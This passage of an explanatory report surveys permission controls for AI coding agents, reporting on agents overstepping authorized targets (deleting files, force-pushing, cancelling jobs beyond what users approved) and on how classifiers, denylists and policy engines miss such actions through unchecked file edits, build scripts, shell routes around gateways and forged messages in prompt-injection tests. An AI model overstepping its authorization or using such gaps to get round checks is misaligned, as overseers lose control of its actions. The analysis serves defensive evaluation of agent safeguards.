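This reply shows that the commands do perform the operations, so the count is a lower bound on what is possible on the test machine. But running a command cannot confirm that the person who wrote a list wanted to block it. If some writers had narrower aims, the share of lists that don't do what their writers intended could be lower than reported, even though every gap is real.

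The limited scope of the tests is another reason to expect more gaps. Chen and Lin used a single Debian image with a standard set of programs, but developers often install many more. They considered each command only on its own. They also left out network operations, because testing these would have required simulated outside servers. The study therefore does not measure how well denylists prevent an agent from sending private data to another computer, which is often harder to undo than a change to a local file.

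Chen and Lin write that a list with a gap "provides no effective protection" for the operation concerned. This is true against an attacker who knows the list and faces no other barrier. But the rest of the permission system determines what happens to a command that the list misses. The same gap can lead to a permission prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode and to immediate execution in OpenCode.

Claude Code's deny rules for file paths can also stop some commands that are missing from a list of command names. They apply even to files that a command uses only through redirection, the shell feature that connects a command's input or output to a file. Chen and Lin's percentages are for command lists alone, without path rules or a sandbox.

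The study also didn't run any agents on real tasks. By count alone, a list with 200 gaps that no agent ever uses in ordinary work would look worse than a list with one gap that agents use every day. The percentages are more informative about deliberate attacks. They don't measure interception coverage, because Chen and Lin compared each command directly with the rules.

### Few deny rules, many broad permissions

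People who write denylists seem to be a minority of those who use these agents. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,853 established open-source projects that had configuration files for AI coding tools as of February 2026. Of the 1,297 projects with files for Claude Code, most had a file of written instructions, but at most 20% had a settings file, which is where permission rules go. Chen and Lin's lists therefore come from people who took a step that most projects skip.

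Deny rules are rarer still in personal settings. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 personal Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub, and only 1.1% contained any deny rule. Claude Code saves a permanent approval in these files when a user chooses "don't ask again", so they are likely to contain mostly allow rules. Some of these developers may have had deny rules in other settings files. The sample is also unusual because developers normally keep personal settings out of shared repositories.

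The allow rules in these files were often very broad. UpGuard found that 22.2% of the files let the agent use the standard deletion command with any arguments, and 19.7% let it push code to a server. It also found that 14.5% let the agent run any Python program, 14.4% let it run any JavaScript program through Node.js, and 2.6% let it start a shell with any command. UpGuard sometimes calls these files "users", but one person can have a separate file for every project.

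Python and Node.js are interpreters, programs that run code written in a particular language. A rule that allows an interpreter with any arguments is far broader than it looks, because the code can read, change or send anything that the user's account can. Such a rule leaves a much larger gap than a missing denylist entry, and denying more commands does little to close it, because deny rules do not apply inside the permitted program.

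Data on Claude Code's active users show the same habit and don't depend on what people publish. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had interpreter rules that were "essentially equivalent in practice".

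Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow rule. If they are shares of all active users, about half of all users have a rule that permits almost anything, including nearly everyone who wrote an allow rule. If they are shares of users with an allow rule, about a quarter of all users have a rule that broad. UpGuard's data can't show which reading is correct because they count project files rather than users, and a person with many projects has many chances to add a broad rule.

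Many users go further and turn off the prompts. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% combines two very different choices, since permanently approving `npm test` permits much less than running a session without prompts. The 25% is more informative because the harness in those sessions no longer prompts the user about unlisted commands, so a gap in a denylist matters more than it would in Manual mode.

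Anthropic published these numbers to support a change to Claude Code's default mode. It interprets them, along with users' approval of 97% of prompts, as a sign that manual review has become a habit. The settings data do not depend on that interpretation, and they describe the situation before the change. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose another default. In this mode, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews tool calls, and the harness suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Those rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

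## Tests of Claude Code's automatic permission check

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model as a classifier to review actions. Since March 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers have published miss rates for this classifier ranging from 5.7% to 81.0%. The rates were measured on very different sets of dangerous actions, and most leave out the actions that auto mode allows without running the classifier.

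### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, describes two layers. One deals with what the agent reads. A probe on Anthropic's servers scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions, and adds a warning before suspicious text reaches the model. The other layer deals with what the agent does, and sorts its actions into three tiers:

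1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run immediately. So do calls that match the user's allow rules, except for the very broad rules that auto mode suspends.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run immediately.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, external tools, edits outside the project and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that the main agent delegates work to.

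Anthropic says that most actions run without reaching the classifier. It says it exempts project edits because a check would slow down routine coding and because users can review the edits later through version control. The second reason works well for source code, which does nothing until someone runs it, but it is weaker if another program acts on a file as soon as the file changes.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, has two stages. The first is a quick filter that is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags an action, the second stage gives the model the same input again and has it reason before deciding. This stage can reduce false alarms by releasing actions that the filter flagged, but it cannot catch the filter's misses because it never reviews actions that the filter passed.

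The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes tool output because most hostile instructions come from there. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at recognizing overeager actions. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

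Because tool output is removed, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. It also may be unable to read the build script that publishes code, although Anthropic instructs it in the prompt to judge an action's real effect and not just its wording. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, the classifier can read the script's text in the tool calls. If a colleague wrote it, the text could appear only in tool output, so the classifier would have only the words `npm run build` to judge the script by, as a human reviewer would.

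More than twenty built-in rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside or weakening security. The prompt also sets a strict standard for consent. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them. The classifier checks a task when the agent hands it to a subagent, because any task would look authorized inside the subagent, where the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message.

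After the classifier blocks an action, the model receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the decision. The model can ignore this instruction, and if its next attempt is an edit inside the project, the classifier does not check it. In the March design, three blocks in a row or 20 in a session stopped the agent and brought in the user, or ended the process if no user was present.

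### What has changed since March

Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the current documentation. Several details of the design have changed as well:

| | March 2026 | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 by default; users can choose another |
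| Input | User messages and tool calls | Also the project's CLAUDE.md file, and the state of uncommitted work before commands that could discard it |
| Direct pushes to the main branch | A rule blocks them | Allowed in the current repository, subject to checks on the content |
| Repeated blocks with no user present | The process ends | The action does not run, but the agent keeps working |
| Edits inside the project | Skip the classifier | Skip the classifier, except for protected paths |

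Anthropic has also divided the rules into soft ones, which the user can override with a specific request, and hard ones, which no request can override. The built-in hard rule covers sending data to outsiders. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the check as part of the request to the main model. If the servers return no verdict, the harness denies the action, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

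Edits to project files still skip the classifier. *Shall We Approve?*, an October 2026 paper based on runs of Claude Code 2.1.288, describes the same behavior. The exceptions are edits to protected paths, which include the repository's internal data, Claude Code's own settings, and files that shells or package managers read when they start. Many of these files can make code run later or change what the agent may do.

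The classifier also catches some harmful edits later. By default, it blocks a commit or push if the change would leak secrets when an automated pipeline runs it. This check doesn't help if the agent edits an ordinary data file that another program reads immediately, because the harm may happen before any commit.

Narrow allow rules still take effect before the classifier, and Anthropic warns that such a rule can let a destructive argument through. To prevent this, users can turn on a setting that suspends all their allow rules for shell commands and sends nearly every shell command to the classifier. When Code Mode is on, the classifier reviews the agent's code once before it runs, but does not review the tool calls that the code makes.

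### Anthropic's first results

With the March design, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

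The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the quick filter had flagged. Anthropic accepted this because the agent has to work for long periods without interruption. A false alarm now usually leads to one retry.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix these errors by rewording the classifier's prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

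The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions. The test set includes an action only if an employee refused it or a later review flagged it, so it contains no overeager actions that went unnoticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the quick filter and to decide what input to give the classifier, so the classifier may do worse on new cases.

The synthetic leaks are much more numerous, and many use obfuscation. But Anthropic generated them to be leaks, so they probably involve less of the ambiguity about consent that caused most misses among the real actions.

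Anthropic considers 17% a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no permission prompts, but concedes that it is arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully.

### Ambiguous requests and unchecked edits

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of consent problem that had caused most of Anthropic's misses. They wrote 128 requests with clear goals but unclear limits. The requests cover four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Within each task, the requests vary in how specific their wording is, how many targets they could cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

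One request asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". A fixed rule uses the ticket, owner and queue to determine which jobs the request authorizes the agent to cancel. The test environment also contains similar-looking jobs that the agent must leave alone.

Ji and colleagues ran the requests in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, using isolated containers and stand-in versions of the usual command-line tools. They took 253 state-changing actions from the session logs. Claude Opus then judged whether each action had stayed within the authorized targets:

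| Actions | Dangerous: blocked | Dangerous: let through | Harmless: blocked | Harmless: let through | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

The 93 edits make up 36.8% of all the actions. Ji and colleagues checked the debug log and found no classifier call for any of them. The classifier had no chance to block these edits, so their 100% miss rate doesn't measure its judgment.

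When an agent could not find the usual command for a task, it edited the file where the test environment listed its jobs or stored objects. The agents were not trying to evade the check. Dangerous edits were most common in the file-deletion task, where auto mode let through 78 of 84 dangerous actions, 49 of them edits. In the job task, agents made 42 edits, but only two affected jobs they should have left alone.

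The 36.8% share depends heavily on this setup and could be far higher or lower in another environment. Ji and colleagues kept the state of each simulated service in a file inside the project, so editing the file counted the same as running the command. On a real cluster, editing a local list of jobs would usually cancel nothing. The gap matters most in projects whose files control real systems, and Ji and colleagues mention configuration management, infrastructure defined in code and data pipelines.

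The classifier received all of the other actions and still had a 70.3% miss rate on them, so unchecked edits can't explain those misses. A likely reason is that the classifier lacked the facts it needed. An agent normally queries the cluster to find out whether a job belongs to the user, but the harness removes the answer before the classifier gets its input. A better model with the same input would still often have to guess.

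Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to how broad a command looks. The miss rate was 94.4% for requests with a single named target and 77.6% for the broadest requests. The evidence is weak because the pattern mostly disappears within individual tasks. The printed confidence intervals for the two rates, 83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%, also overlap, although Ji and colleagues state that they do not.

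The classifier was stricter when the stakes were higher, but not much more accurate. Between the low-risk and high-risk versions of the requests, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with permission checks turned off. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without the checks and 32.8% with auto mode. The difference is four tasks out of 128, which could easily be chance with only one run per request.

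The labels add some uncertainty. A human annotator checked 50 of the 253 actions and agreed with Claude Opus's labels on 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels changes the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. But at the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of the 253 labels would be in dispute. All six disputes concerned file edits, so the uncertainty affects the 81.0% figure more than the 70.3% figure.

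Ji and colleagues consider their results consistent with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected cases in which an agent accidentally overstepped during ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and made the requests vague. A classifier can do reasonably well on accidental oversteps and badly on these deliberately difficult cases. Of the two headline rates, 70.3% is more comparable to Anthropic's figure because both cover only actions the classifier judged. Neither headline rate estimates how often the current version misses a dangerous action in everyday use.

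### Human reviewers and the classifier

Anthropic argued for making auto mode the default in August 2026 by comparing it with human review. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. People have more to disagree with in a plan than in a routine command, and neither rate measures whether they would notice a dangerous command.

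Anthropic tested that question more directly in a controlled study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

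The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. They refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

This is strong evidence that people who answer many prompts overlook dangerous ones, but the exact size of the difference is less certain. The testers had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and if they had little to do with the tester's task, nothing in the session would have looked like consent. That would make them easier for the classifier to catch than the overeager actions in Anthropic's March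 test. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either side of the comparison.

The 89% also means that auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, and Apollo tested it again. The second test included attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

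On these unseen attacks, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The overall figures include the attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence that the changes work in general. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the revised classifier, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from blocking more actions overall.

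Anthropic describes the pilot as joint work and does not say who paid for it. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* also presents it as a campaign with Anthropic. Apollo is developing its own monitoring tool for coding agents.

Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic reviewer and 19.03% with full access.

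The result reflects the Claude models more than auto mode. With permission prompts turned off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The classifier and the probe therefore had almost no otherwise successful attacks to stop. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection instead of the vendors' versions, and Anthropic advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying model.

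A score of zero on 72 scenarios does not mean that other attacks will fail. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Johann Rehberger, 2026) reports that, in a small sample, a targeted attack outside that test set succeeded 60% to 80% of the time against Opus 5 in auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison, who accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, asked for more independent confirmation the day after Anthropic published its results.

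### Which tests can find an unchecked route

Only Ji and colleagues measured coverage directly. They gave the agent a task, let it choose how to carry it out, and counted every state-changing action in the log, including those that never reached the classifier. They counted at the level of tool calls, so their figures include file edits that skip the check, but if an approved program starts several others, the whole sequence may count as a single action.

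Trajectory Labs counted harmful outcomes, so its test could have detected harm done through a route the classifier does not check. But its results do not separate that harm from harm caused by the classifier's mistakes, and the models resisted the attacks so consistently that there were few chances to observe either.

The other tests measure only the reviewer's judgment. Anthropic's three sets, the tester study and Apollo's attacks all present an action to the reviewer and record the decision. *Ajar* (2026), a September study of several defenses for agents, does the same with individual tool calls. It used an instruction in the system prompt to lead the agent to propose a particular call, then recorded auto mode's verdict. Auto mode's score excludes calls the model never issued. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because it treated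 the message as consent.

These tests can show whether a new classifier is better than an old one, but none of them would detect a change in the second tier. If Anthropic began sending every project edit to the classifier, the 17% and 89% figures would stay the same, even though the 51 dangerous edits in the study by Ji and colleagues would be checked for the first time.

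## Policy-as-code engines and how they have been evaluated

Policy-as-code is an alternative to having a language model review each action. People write rules in a formal language, keep them under version control and test them. A separate program, called a policy engine, checks each request against the rules. The same request, with the same facts, always gets the same verdict.

The engine is the decision point, which receives a description of an action and returns a verdict. The enforcement point holds the action until the verdict arrives, then runs or refuses it. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine with its own rule language, Rego, only makes decisions, and the application that queries it has to act on them. Cedar, an open-source policy language and engine from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works the same way. Even a correct decision therefore has no effect on an action that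 the enforcement point does not hold.

### Three rules and three requests

Suppose a company lets its coding agent build software and publish code through two tools, `RunBuild` and `Push`. A small Cedar policy for these tools could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"RunBuild", resource);

permit (principal, action == Action::"Push", resource)
when { context.branch != "main" };

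forbid (principal, action == Action::"Push", resource)
when { context.filesChanged > 100 };
```

The agent may run the build. It may push code to any branch except `main`, from which the team releases its software. It may never push a change to more than 100 files.

Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference, unlike in OpenCode.

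| Request | Matching rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Run the build | The `permit` for builds | Allow |
| Push 240 files to the branch `login-fix` | The `permit` for pushes and the `forbid` | Deny, because a `forbid` overrides every `permit` |
| Push 3 files to `main` | None | Deny, because no rule permits it |

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how a request travels through Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents. For the push of 240 files, the steps would be:

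1. The agent sends the tool call to AgentCore Gateway, a server between the agent and its remote tools. A signed token identifies the user.
2. The gateway passes the engine a request with four parts: the principal (the user), the action (`Push`), the resource (in AgentCore, the gateway) and the context (the arguments, here the branch and the number of files).
3. The engine compares the request with all the rules and returns "deny".
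4. The gateway refuses the call, so the tool never receives it.

Some facts in a request are more reliable than others. The user's identity comes from the token, so the model cannot invent it, but the model does supply the arguments of the tool call. One of AWS's sample policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from those arguments. If the model supplies the wrong date, the engine's decision can be wrong even though it applies the rule correctly. Taking the date from the shop's order records would fix this.

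### What tests and proofs establish about a policy

Much of the case for policy-as-code rests on ordinary software practice. Version control records who changed each rule and when, and a colleague can review a change before it takes effect. Security staff can tighten a rule in one place without editing every agent's code. The engine's log gives auditors a list of requests and verdicts.

Each row of the table above could also serve as an automatic test that runs after every change to the policy. A test checks only one request, but automated analysis can cover all possible requests. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between requests, so a program can translate a policy into logical formulas and analyze them. This analysis avoids the undecidability that limits program checkers, because the engine evaluates a few fields in a request and does not predict what a program will do.

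AWS gives several examples of errors that this analysis finds. A rule that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once can never allow anything. A `permit` for small refunds has no effect if a broader `forbid` covers the same customers and amounts. In another example, adding a condition to an exception makes the policy more permissive, although the change looks like a restriction. The analysis shows that the new policy allows an order for 73 units of a limited-edition product that the old policy would have refused.

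Analyzing the rules alone cannot establish that they match what their author wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* accidentally illustrates this with a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" and a sample policy that permits only amounts below $500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The policy has no internal contradiction for a tool to find. Rashidi found that all the enforcement mechanisms in the 39-paper survey assume an honest policy author and do not address mistakes in writing policies.

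Trying a policy on real traffic can reveal some of these mistakes. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting where the engine evaluates a new policy on every request but the gateway does not act on the result. The log counts the requests whose verdict the new policy would have changed, so a team can see what legitimate work the policy would block.

Suppose the team proves that its three-rule policy never allows a push to `main`. The proof shows that the engine would deny every request to push to `main`. But the policy also allows the build, and a build script can push to `main` by starting git itself, as in the earlier npm example. The engine never receives that push as a request, so the proof, though correct, doesn't cover it. Log-only testing would miss the push for the same reason, and the audit log would show one approved build.

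### Where agent systems place the enforcement point

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) enforces rules within LangChain, a framework for developing agents. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For a coding agent, the event is an attempt to run Python code, and the conditions examine the code's text. AgentSpec can therefore examine more than a command gate that receives only a script's name, but it still has to recognize dangerous code from its text.

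*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a policy check between an agent and its tools. It assumes that all of the agent's external effects occur through tool calls. Developers can build Progent into an agent as a library, or users can route an agent's traffic through a Progent proxy without changing the agent. The proxy does not protect built-in tools, which in terminal agents usually include the shell and file editor.

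*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification that uses the hooks of existing harnesses, including Claude Code's. A passport is a signed record of what an agent may do, with limits such as a maximum payment. Before each tool call, the hook requests a decision from a policy engine, and it blocks the call if the engine is unavailable. The hosted engine took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, not counting the client's network delay. Uchibeke assumes that the harness always calls the hook, and excludes actions that do not pass through a tool call.

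Amazon enforces policies at the gateway, outside the agent's own software. The policy feature has been open to all customers since March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that AWS added support for its Guardrails in June. A Cedar rule can now depend on a confidence score, such as one for whether a message contains violent content. Cedar still applies the threshold exactly, but an inaccurate score can lead to the wrong decision.

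AWS describes central authorization as a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, but also states that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway. If an agent also has a shell and an open network connection, its programs can contact a service without going through the gateway, and the guarantee doesn't cover those requests.

Teams also have to check that enforcement is on. According to AWS's documentation, an engine enforces its policies by default when a team attaches it to a gateway. But an alpha AWS module for setting up AgentCore through code defaults to log-only mode, which records violations without blocking them.

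### Tests of AgentSpec and Progent

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 25 kinds of risky code and 30 cases of each. They wrote rules based on the benchmark's descriptions of the risks and report that the rules prevented unsafe execution in over 90% of cases.

The agent tried to run code in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The share rises to 91% when two kinds of flaw that the agent's code turned out not to contain are excluded. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run.

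OpenAI's o1 model then wrote the rules, with a tenth of the cases as examples. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some of the failures resembled the gaps in Chen and Lin's denylists, because the rules protected the sensitive files named in the examples but missed similar ones.

In both tests, the rule writer had a description of the danger in advance, which people protecting a real project often lack. RedCode-Exec also contains no ordinary programming tasks, so the results do not include a false-alarm rate for everyday coding.

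Progent uses a language model to write policies but not to apply them. The model drafts a policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A change that allows no new tool calls counts as narrowing and takes effect at once. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, classifies each change. An instruction planted in an email might lead the model to propose a new permission, but the permission would not take effect without approval.

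Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which agents encounter planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, messaging and office work, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, but as a result the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to the main results. Those results mainly show that GPT-4o wrote narrow policies. On AgentDojo, a policy that stayed fixed after the user's request already cut successful attacks to 2.5%, and human review of the initial policy and all expansions cut them to zero. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so the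 review would take little time.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. A complete policy is easier to write for these benchmarks than for a terminal. An email tool has a separate recipient field, which a rule can restrict to one address. A shell tool takes a whole command line as its argument, and that command line can start any program, so a rule about that argument has the same difficulties as a command gate.

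### The Passport's fall from 74.6% to 0%

Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. At the easiest level, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

Apart from a few early attempts, the check was running at both the easiest and hardest levels, so these figures do not compare an agent with the Passport to one without it. The policy at the easiest level allowed payments to any recipient, so the check was right to let them through. The policy at the hardest level allowed no payments, so any working check would score 0% there, as would an agent with no payment tool.

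In a follow-up, Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, acknowledges that the zero at the hardest level follows from the policy's construction, and provides a better comparison. The study replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models in a simulated bank, with and without the check:

| Level | Payments the policy permits | Forbidden transfers without the check | Forbidden transfers with the check |
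|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To any recipient, up to a limit | Not a test of forbidden recipients | Not a test of forbidden recipients |
| 2 to 4 | To one or three approved recipients, up to a limit | 140 of 76,842 runs | 0 of 69,297 runs |
| 5 | None | 5,362 of 22,320 runs | 0 of 20,109 runs |

Levels 2 to 4 are the informative ones because the check has to distinguish permitted recipients from forbidden ones. The rate there fell from 0.18% to zero, a much smaller drop than the original figures suggest. Payments still went through in 25,370 of the runs, so the check was not refusing everything. At Level 5, the prompt told the model to call the transfer tool and said that a guard would intercept the call, so the high rate without the check is weak evidence of how easily attackers can mislead a model.

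The evidence is also weaker than the number of runs suggests, because the 140 forbidden transfers came from only 24 of 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Uchibeke therefore calculates the uncertainty by session and gives an upper bound of 0.38% for the rate with the check in place.

Of the 140 transfers, 112 came from attacks with a forged message stating that the recipient had already passed verification. Seven models acted on such messages. Unlike a reviewer that can be persuaded, the policy engine was unaffected by the forgeries, because it ignored the conversation and compared the actual recipient with the approved list.

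The simulated bank had one transfer tool, and the check was designed to examine every call to it. Uchibeke notes that such a system can fail if calls bypass the check. The original specification also judged each call separately, so a series of permitted calls could add up to a forbidden result. All the requests came from attacks, so neither study gives a false-alarm rate for legitimate customers. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the tested software, but released the data and analysis code so that others can recompute the main results.

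### Instructions that need context

These tests start with a policy, or with a task specific enough for a model to write one from it. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how specific people's instructions to coding agents are. They collected the instruction files of 64 popular projects, giving priority to recent projects about AI agents, and split the files into single statements. AI agents labelled the statements, and human annotators checked a sample of 100.

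| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 2,116 | |
| Policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on an action | 1,361 | 64% of statements |
| Policies whose violation would be visible to the system | 1,127 | 83% of policies |
| Visible policies specific enough to enforce as written | About 300 | 26.4% of visible policies |
| Visible policies that need facts about the project | About 720 | 64.2% of visible policies |
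| Visible policies that need facts about the current task | About 110 | 9.4% of visible policies |

A ban on pushing directly to `main` is specific enough to enforce as written. To enforce an instruction to run the full test suite before committing, someone first has to find out which command runs the tests. Enforcing a ban on updating dependencies without approval requires knowing what the user has approved in the current session.

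The "visible" category is broad enough to include rules about the contents of files, such as a preference for one programming construct over another. By the study's percentages, these rules account for roughly 220 of the 300 policies that are specific enough to enforce. Fixed rules about commands, file access or network connections could enforce the other 80 or so as written, which is about 6% of the 1,361 policies. Yan's figure for Claude Code's built-in controls was similarly low.

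Zheng and colleagues conclude that fixed rules can cover only the self-contained policies. This is true of generic rules that a vendor might ship to every customer, but rules written for a particular project can cover more. Once a developer has identified the project's test command, a rule can name it, and the rule stays correct until the project changes. Policies that depend on the current task are harder because someone has to supply new facts in each session.

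In 81% of the projects, at least one policy depends on earlier events, and 95% of these policies need context from the project or task. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so to enforce "test before committing", another component would have to record the test result and include it in the request. ActPlane has agents write concrete rules and enforces them in the operating system.

### Language models as judges of authorization

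If an instruction is too vague for a fixed rule, a team might ask a language model whether an action is authorized. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such guards. Its benchmark has 50 scenarios, each with one operation in four contexts, two where it is authorized and two where it is not. For instance, a refund may be permitted while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. A guard that always allows or always blocks gets half the cases wrong.

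Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. Nemotron let through 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. Qwen3Guard, which checks for unsafe content rather than missing permission, let through 72.

Jing and colleagues also gave three models 1,215 requests from public examples for Cedar and for OpenFGA, an engine that derives permissions from relationships such as ownership. The engines' decisions served as the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. GPT-OSS Safeguard, despite its perfect score on the scenarios, refused 174 of the 767 authorized requests, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden ones. A team that already has a formal policy and the relevant facts has little reason to replace the engine with a model.

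A low miss rate can also come from a guard that isn't working. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to return a structured review with its findings and evidence, and none of the 80 forbidden actions went ahead. But the model refused only 22 of them, and the software blocked the other 58 by default because it could not extract a usable decision from the model's reply. Only ten of the 80 authorized actions went ahead. When Jing and colleagues forced the replies into a fixed format, the guard still stopped every forbidden action and let 71 authorized ones through.

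Adding a second guard can also block authorized requests. When GPT-OSS Safeguard reviewed the Cedar and OpenFGA requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved, it caught the only wrong approval but refused 171 authorized requests.

### What strict enforcement costs

A policy can also be so strict that agents fail at legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Permission Denied*, testing 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran each task three times under each of three policies: no restrictions, no administrator rights, and a strict policy that also limited network access and made most of the file system read-only. The operating system enforced the restrictions on every process, so the study measured how agents cope with limits, not whether they choose to obey them.

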